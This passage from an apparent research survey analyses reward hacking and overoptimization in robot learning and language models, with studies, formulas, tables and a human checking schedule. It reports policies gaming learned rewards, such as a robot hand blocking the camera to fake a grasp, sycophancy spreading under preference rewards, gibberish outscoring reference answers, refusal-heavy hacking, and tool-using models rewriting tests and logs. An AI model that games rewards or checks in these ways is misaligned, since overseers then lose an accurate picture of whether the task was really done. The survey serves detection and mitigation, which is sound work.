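The last two columns also show that the questions did more than catch exploits. In the combined method, answering "yes" added the queried state to the examples of success, while answering "no" changed nothing because the state was already among the negatives. The improvement from 0% to 100% on the mug task therefore seems to have come from new examples of success, not from newly discovered failures. This fits the earlier evidence that treating all of the policy's behaviour as failure works badly when success examples are scarce.

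Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked for more detailed labels in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. While watching a recording, a person drew a curve showing how close the robot was to completing the task at each moment. The reward model learned to rank moments within an episode, because people agreed on which moments were better but used the scale differently.

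People sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. These were 1.6% to 3.2% of the stored episodes. In the first round, the researchers chose demonstrations at random. Later, they mostly chose episodes from the trained policies.

After the first round, policies often exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for high rewards for undesired behaviour. When this happened, a person sketched some of the episodes involved, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. The reward model's predictions usually became satisfactory after two or three rounds. The final policies lifted the block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60% under normal conditions. The extra sketches may not fully explain these results, since each round also added robot data for training the policy.

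In a separate experiment, a person corrected the reward model while the robot learned to insert a USB key. After 100 sketched demonstrations, about 65 more sketches over eight hours were enough for a success rate above 80%, averaged over three runs.

### Confirmations from an operator

*EvoHIL* gets its human labels from an operator who already supervises the robot and confirms when it has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues use each confirmed frame as a positive example and every other frame as a possible negative, even if the classifier scored it as a success. A wrongly rewarded failure can therefore be used as a correct negative without extra work, and the classifier can't reinforce its mistakes by labelling them as successes.

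The weakness is that a success can go unconfirmed and be counted as a negative. This can happen when the classifier recognises a success and ends the episode before the operator confirms it. Operators may also confirm successes more often in some conditions than in others. If they confirm 90% of successes in bright light but only 50% in dim light, the classifier can learn to give lower scores to successes in dim light.

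Zhang and colleagues tested the updates on two tasks by changing the scene twice during training. They measured how well the classifier agreed with the operator's confirmations, on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Agreement at the end, updated | Agreement at the end, fixed | Success with updates | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing candy | 96% | 46% | 93% | 70% |
| Stowing a medicine box | 91% | 40% | 73% | 47% |

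The agreement figures are a poor measure of true success, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a success that the operator didn't confirm counts as an error. The success rates, which they measured under changed lighting, are more direct evidence that the updates helped. But these rates come from one selected policy per condition, and only 30 trials for the versions without updates, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

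A better reward model can reduce the operator's work. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used a learned reward on three real-robot tasks, so the operator no longer had to press a key to mark success. The operator intervened less often as training went on, and the success rate rose steadily. With RoboReward, which had trouble telling near-successes from real ones, interventions stayed frequent and the success rate did not improve reliably. Frequent interventions are therefore a useful warning sign, but infrequent ones are less reassuring because the operator won't correct a failure that looks like success.

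### When the person is fooled too

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human evaluators watched through that camera and preferred these clips, and the reward model learned from their preferences.

Larger samples wouldn't have helped, because the evaluators misjudged the behaviour they needed to catch. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

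A single image can't show distance along the line of sight, so a hand 10 cm in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. A second camera at the side solves this by showing the gap. Cabi and colleagues recorded every episode with six cameras but used only two for their lifting and stacking policies, so a person could have checked a suspicious grasp from other angles.

If the reward model also receives the second view, the policy has to find behaviour that looks right from both cameras, which is harder. But training then also favours behaviour that looks right from the second camera, so that view becomes a less independent check. With three cameras, the reward model could use two and the person could keep the third for inspection.

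*HiL-ResRL* (2026) uses the operator's judgement as the true outcome because blocked views make automatic classifiers unreliable for delicate tasks. An operator in the room can look around the robot's arm, but would lose much of this advantage when judging a recording from the robot's camera.

In a simulator, a program can check whether both fingers touch the object and whether the object has left the table. The camera angle doesn't matter, and the program can check every rollout, so there is no sampling error. But it checks only what someone thought to include. Luo and colleagues had to measure the upper drawer separately to see that many of the new successes also opened it.

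### A checking schedule for one training run

The following schedule is for a real robot training on one instruction for 5,000 rollouts of 20 seconds each. Its numbers come from the calculations above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When | What to judge | Number of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | random rollouts of the initial policy | 300 |
| After 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 rollouts | 50 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring, chosen at random from the latest 500 | 400 in total |
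| When the average reward jumps | random high-scoring rollouts since the jump | 20 each time |
| After training | random rollouts of the final policy from the same starting scenes | 300 |

Before training, someone should watch the examples of success, because they may include failures. About 15% of the human demonstrations that Cabi and colleagues collected did not complete the task. The 300 rollouts of the initial policy then give its success rate, and have a 95% chance of including any given type of failure that occurs at least 1% of the time. They can also be used for Luo and colleagues' check on whether the reward is likely to make a known failure more common.

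At each interval, the sample should include 50 high-scoring rollouts, to find exploits, and 50 low-scoring ones, to find successes that the reward model missed. Checking 50 high-scoring rollouts gives a 95% chance of finding an exploit that makes up 6% of the rewarded rollouts. The person should judge all 100 from a camera that the reward model doesn't use, without seeing the scores. If several failures show the same behaviour, training should stop while people label more examples of it and retrain the reward model.

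A jump in reward needs to be defined in advance. One option is to compare the average score of the latest 100 rollouts with that of the 100 before. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a rise of more than 0.13 is unlikely to be due to chance. If an exploit caused that rise by raising scores from 0.3 to 0.9, it must have spread to about another fifth of all rollouts. Checking 14 high-scoring rollouts would then give a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, and checking 20 would leave some margin.

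This alarm can't replace the regular checks, because exploitation can grow slowly. In Luo and colleagues' main drawer experiment, wrong-object failures became much more common, but the rise in average score would never have set off the alarm if it had been spread evenly over the run.

After training, the person judges the final policy's rollouts without knowing which policy produced them, and the same saved reward model scores both sets of 300. If rewarded failures rose from 14% to 25%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so the increase would be clear, whereas a rise from 1% to 2% would not be. Watching all 1,000 scheduled rollouts at normal speed takes about five and a half hours, compared with 28 hours of robot time for training.

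## Do reward models for language models fail in the same way?

It would take far more human judgements to measure how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger, across reward models of many sizes, than to check a single training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people.

The setting resembles the robot one, with a prompt as the instruction and a written response as the rollout. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between two responses, much as in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments.

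### A large model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the gold score in place of true success.

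They optimized with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only reinforcement learning changes the policy. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The fitted curves are

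$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means errors cancel the gain sooner. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, which is a known flaw.

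The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the highest-reward answer among ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher reward but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

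### Finding the peak

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. The gain there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$ and falls back to zero at $d=5$. The KL divergence at the peak is 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the gain peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak gain is 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20.

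Dividing each curve by its peak gain and setting $x=d/d^*$ removes both constants. The remaining share of the peak gain is $2x-x^2$ for best-of-$n$ and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 75% | 85% |
| half | 91% | 95% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

If the curves hold, missing the peak by a factor of two lowers the gold score only a little. But the learned reward doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall. The KL divergence at the peak for one method also can't be used for the other, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain.

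Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. Then the share of any gain in reward that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of each gain in reward is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

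Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

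### Why a low average error is not enough

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. A reward model's low training error does not guarantee that a policy optimized against it will have low regret. Fluri and colleagues (2025) treat this problem in general terms.

Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by $\varepsilon$ on average over the initial policy's responses. Now consider all policies that make no response more than $C$ times as likely as it was. Under any of them, the average error is at most $C\varepsilon$. The policy with the highest learned reward may be overrated by that much, and the truly best one underrated by as much, so

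$$\text{regret}\le 2C\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $C=10$, the regret is at most 0.02. With $C=1{,}000$, the limit is 2, which is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1. The guarantee also requires an error rate measured on the initial policy's own responses, not one from a benchmark with other responses.

Large losses can occur. For example, a reward model might judge every response correctly except for one kind of wrong answer, which it scores above everything else. If this answer makes up one response in 1,000, the model is 99.9% accurate. Best-of-10 sampling returns the wrong answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it about 63% of the time.

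*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's reference answers. Ordinary accuracy still has some value, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization about equally well, whatever their size.

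### Why flattery can spread under a reward that prefers honesty

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a natural test of whether the drawer result applies to text. Researchers have documented it in answers to political, medical and mathematical questions, and some forms become stronger after training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that these studies don't establish whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

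Sycophancy increases if sycophantic responses earn a higher average reward than the average over all responses, which is the same condition Luo and colleagues used for robots. Suppose a user states something false, and the initial policy answers in three ways.

| Response | Initial share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 30% | 0.8 |
| Agrees with the user | 20% | 0.6 |
| Vague or off the point | 50% | 0.3 |

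The overall average is 0.51, so agreement becomes more common even though the reward model prefers the correction. Both replace some of the vague answers. Flattery can therefore spread even if the reward model has no general preference for it.

The condition assumes that the reward is fixed, that the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point, and that averages are taken over the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. Under stronger optimization, corrections would eventually replace agreement unless a few flattering answers scored higher than the best corrections.

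### What more comparisons buy

More training data should let a policy optimize harder before its quality falls, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how much harder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a policy has a KL budget $K$ and the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

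$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the budget grow with $\log(pM)$.

More data therefore helps slowly. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to the suitable budget. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

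The proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about responses outside the data. Neural networks are useful because they do generalise. The second is that the researchers choose which pairs to compare before they know anything about the rewards, so the limit doesn't cover a loop in which people label whatever the current reward model scores highly.

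To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached for each amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that model's results aren't enough to distinguish the two logarithmic forms. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better.

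A second test reweighted the same stored responses by their rewards and gave similar results. Neither test trained a policy, so neither could reveal an exploit that the initial policy never produced.

### Larger policies and better rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained policies on questions about images, where the policy should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. All three rewards were written rules rather than learned models. The first scored only the decision to answer or refuse. The second added points for words shared with a reference answer, and the third also rewarded mentioning objects in the image.

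A separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response evaded the task, for example by refusing a harmless question. The table shows the share of responses it classed as hacking.

| Policy size | Decision only | Plus reference words | Plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

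Increasing model size and using a better reward both reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. Even at 32B, the judge rated 54.9% of responses worse than the starting policy's under the first reward and 26.4% under the second.

The first reward's scores help explain the refusals. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. Each rule favours the right decision, but together they favour refusal when the policy is unsure. If the policy assigns probability $p$ to a question being risky, its expected score is $4.5p-1.5$ for refusing and $1.5-4.5p$ for answering, so refusing is better whenever $p$ exceeds one third. In the training data, 234 of 649 questions were risky, or 36%. A policy that ignored every image and always refused would therefore have averaged 0.12 points, compared with −0.12 for one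 that always answered, before small adjustments for length and repetition.

The hacking rates describe the policy after training, so they don't show by themselves that hacking increased. The paper also measures hacking among only the responses that earned more reward than the starting policy's response to the same question. Hacking was more common among these in several settings, which shows that the gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses, but the paper still doesn't report the starting policy's hacking rate for comparison. The stronger evidence is that the judge's scores for the 2B policy fell by an average of 0.98 on a ten-point scale under the first reward.

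Gao and colleagues found a weaker effect of policy size. Their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than their 1.2-billion-parameter one. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between reward and gold score was about the same. They warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that are. Current language models are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they tested.

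### KL penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A KL penalty is the standard protection against overoptimization, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had little benefit over early stopping. At the same distance from the initial policy, training with the penalty produced a higher learned reward but no measurable improvement in the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

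A weak KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting a loophole. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained one. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the training reward reached almost 0.9 within about 50 steps. True reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and reached zero after two. The policy exploited a flaw in the problems rather than an error in a learned reward model, and the study doesn't show what a stronger penalty would have done.

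Stopping at the peak would have kept most of the true reward in that run, but finding the peak requires a test without the loophole. Stopping early also doesn't help if exploitation and success rise together from the start, as they did on the drawer task.

Deng and colleagues' remedy limits the direction of training rather than its length. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update along those directions. After two passes, true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. The method requires clean examples of the task, and this preliminary study tested it on one small model.

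An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also helped only partly in image generation, according to research cited in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*.

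Shared errors explain why the benefit is limited. If the noise in any two reward models has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $k$ of them leaves a noise variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

In the earlier case, half of each gain in reward was real. Using five models with independent noise raises that share to 83%. If their noise is correlated at $\rho=0.5$, five models raise it to 63%, and no number of models can raise it above 67%.

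Using an ensemble's lowest score instead of its average has the same weakness. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both favoured the wrong drawer, so the lower of their scores would probably have favoured it too. Ensembles should work best against errors that arise by chance in training a single model, but they can't supply a distinction that is missing from all the training data.

### Repeated rounds and trained critics

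Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. In the invented example, covering the same total distance in four rounds instead of one raises the gain from 1.8 to 4.3.

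That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It also increases without limit as the rounds become shorter, because each round starts again on the steepest part of the curve, where the formula is known to be wrong. Gao and colleagues say that the estimate can hold only up to some number of rounds. Even if the assumptions were right, retraining would not reduce the loss from random noise, which is part of $\alpha$.

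There are also reasons to expect worse. Wang and colleagues argue that when reward models and policies adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots rather than removing them. This could happen if people judge the new responses by the same superficial features as before. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, continued feedback corrected exploits, but mostly with labels from a program that had access to the true score.

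A trained critic looks for the policy's current mistakes instead of giving an overall score. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote short biographies, and a second model, the critic, picked out one claim in each that was likely to be false. An external checker compared the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earned the reward if the claim was false, the writer earned it otherwise, and both models kept training.

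The critic matters because most claims are true. The best eight-sentence biographies contained about 27 claims each, of which three were false. Checking one claim at random would catch an error only 11% of the time, so the writer would usually earn its reward. A critic that learns where the writer tends to go wrong makes that single check much more likely to find an error.

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter writer, tested on 50 people who were not in the training set. ArmoRM is a fixed general reward model.

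| Training | Four sentences: true / false claims | Eight sentences: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 / 5.5 | 22.5 / 12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 13.0 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 8.9 |
| Every claim checked | 13.3 / 3.6 | 25.1 / 3.8 |
| Trained critic | 13.1 / 3.4 | 24.3 / 3.0 |

For eight sentences, the critic needed 76,800 checks, while checking every claim took 438,949. Wu and colleagues also report better results with critics that keep training than with fixed ones.

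With ArmoRM, true and false claims both increased in the four-sentence biographies. A 4-billion-parameter writer showed the same pattern more strongly, with true claims rising from 10.1 to 14.5 and false ones from 6.4 to 8.7. This resembles the case of the drawer robot, although the study doesn't report how much reward the false claims earned. In the eight-sentence biographies, false claims became rarer under ArmoRM.

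The comparison favours the critic in one respect, because the checker that supplied its training reward also measured the final result, so an error in the checker could raise both. ArmoRM had no such advantage. If the checker is reliable, it also prevents AGILE's difficulty with mislabelled successes, because the critic gets no reward for calling a true claim false.

### How closely robots and language models compare

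Selection acts on reward errors in the same way in language models and robotics. Best-of-$n$ picks out answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, much as Luo and colleagues' robot settled on the noise sequences that scored well. This part of the analogy depends only on the scores and on how often each outcome occurs, so it should hold for any fixed reward model.

Overall accuracy can be misleading for text reward models too. Robometer's overall accuracy hid its confusion between two drawers, and Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model for text may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

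Both fields also need a measure of success that the policy hasn't trained on, which is harder to get for language models. A simulator can often check whether a robot succeeded, but most written answers have to be judged by a person or another model, either of which may share the reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model and smaller reward models may be correlated in this way. If both overvalue long answers, the gold score will keep rising after the answers have started getting worse. Most text therefore has no equivalent of the precise counts from the robot experiments, though programs with tests and mathematics problems with known answers come closer.

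Language models start out stronger, so the drawer task is also weaker evidence about how long their successes and exploits can increase together. On that task, 69% of the initial rollouts were failures that achieved little, so successes and wrong-object failures could both become more common by replacing them. If only 10% of a language model's answers are equally poor, good answers and exploits together can gain at most 10 percentage points before one has to displace the other, so the period in which both increase may be shorter. The experiments that began with random behaviour, such as AGILE and the kneeling humanoid, are even less informative about a policy that can already do most of the task.

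That starting point also helps Luo and colleagues' check before training. A language model can usually flatter, pad and bluff from the outset, so a sample of its initial responses is likely to contain these failures. A robot may discover an exploit only after training has led it to a new position, such as one where its arm blocks the camera. A written answer can't change what the reward model sees in this way, so predictions from the initial policy's responses should be more reliable for single answers than for robots. The advantage shrinks when a language model acts through tools, because some exploits then depend on actions that change the evidence, such as the rewritten tests and altered logs that Wang and colleagues list.

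The last difference is that large reward models for text usually stay fixed within a round, and people or other models label the responses between rounds. The late decline in AGILE, where the discriminator kept training on mislabelled successes, is therefore poor evidence about how such a reward model will fail. Assemble-Nut and the drawer experiments are better evidence because their reward models were also fixed. But they cover only a single round, so they can't show whether the next reward model would correct the exploit or learn to reward it again.
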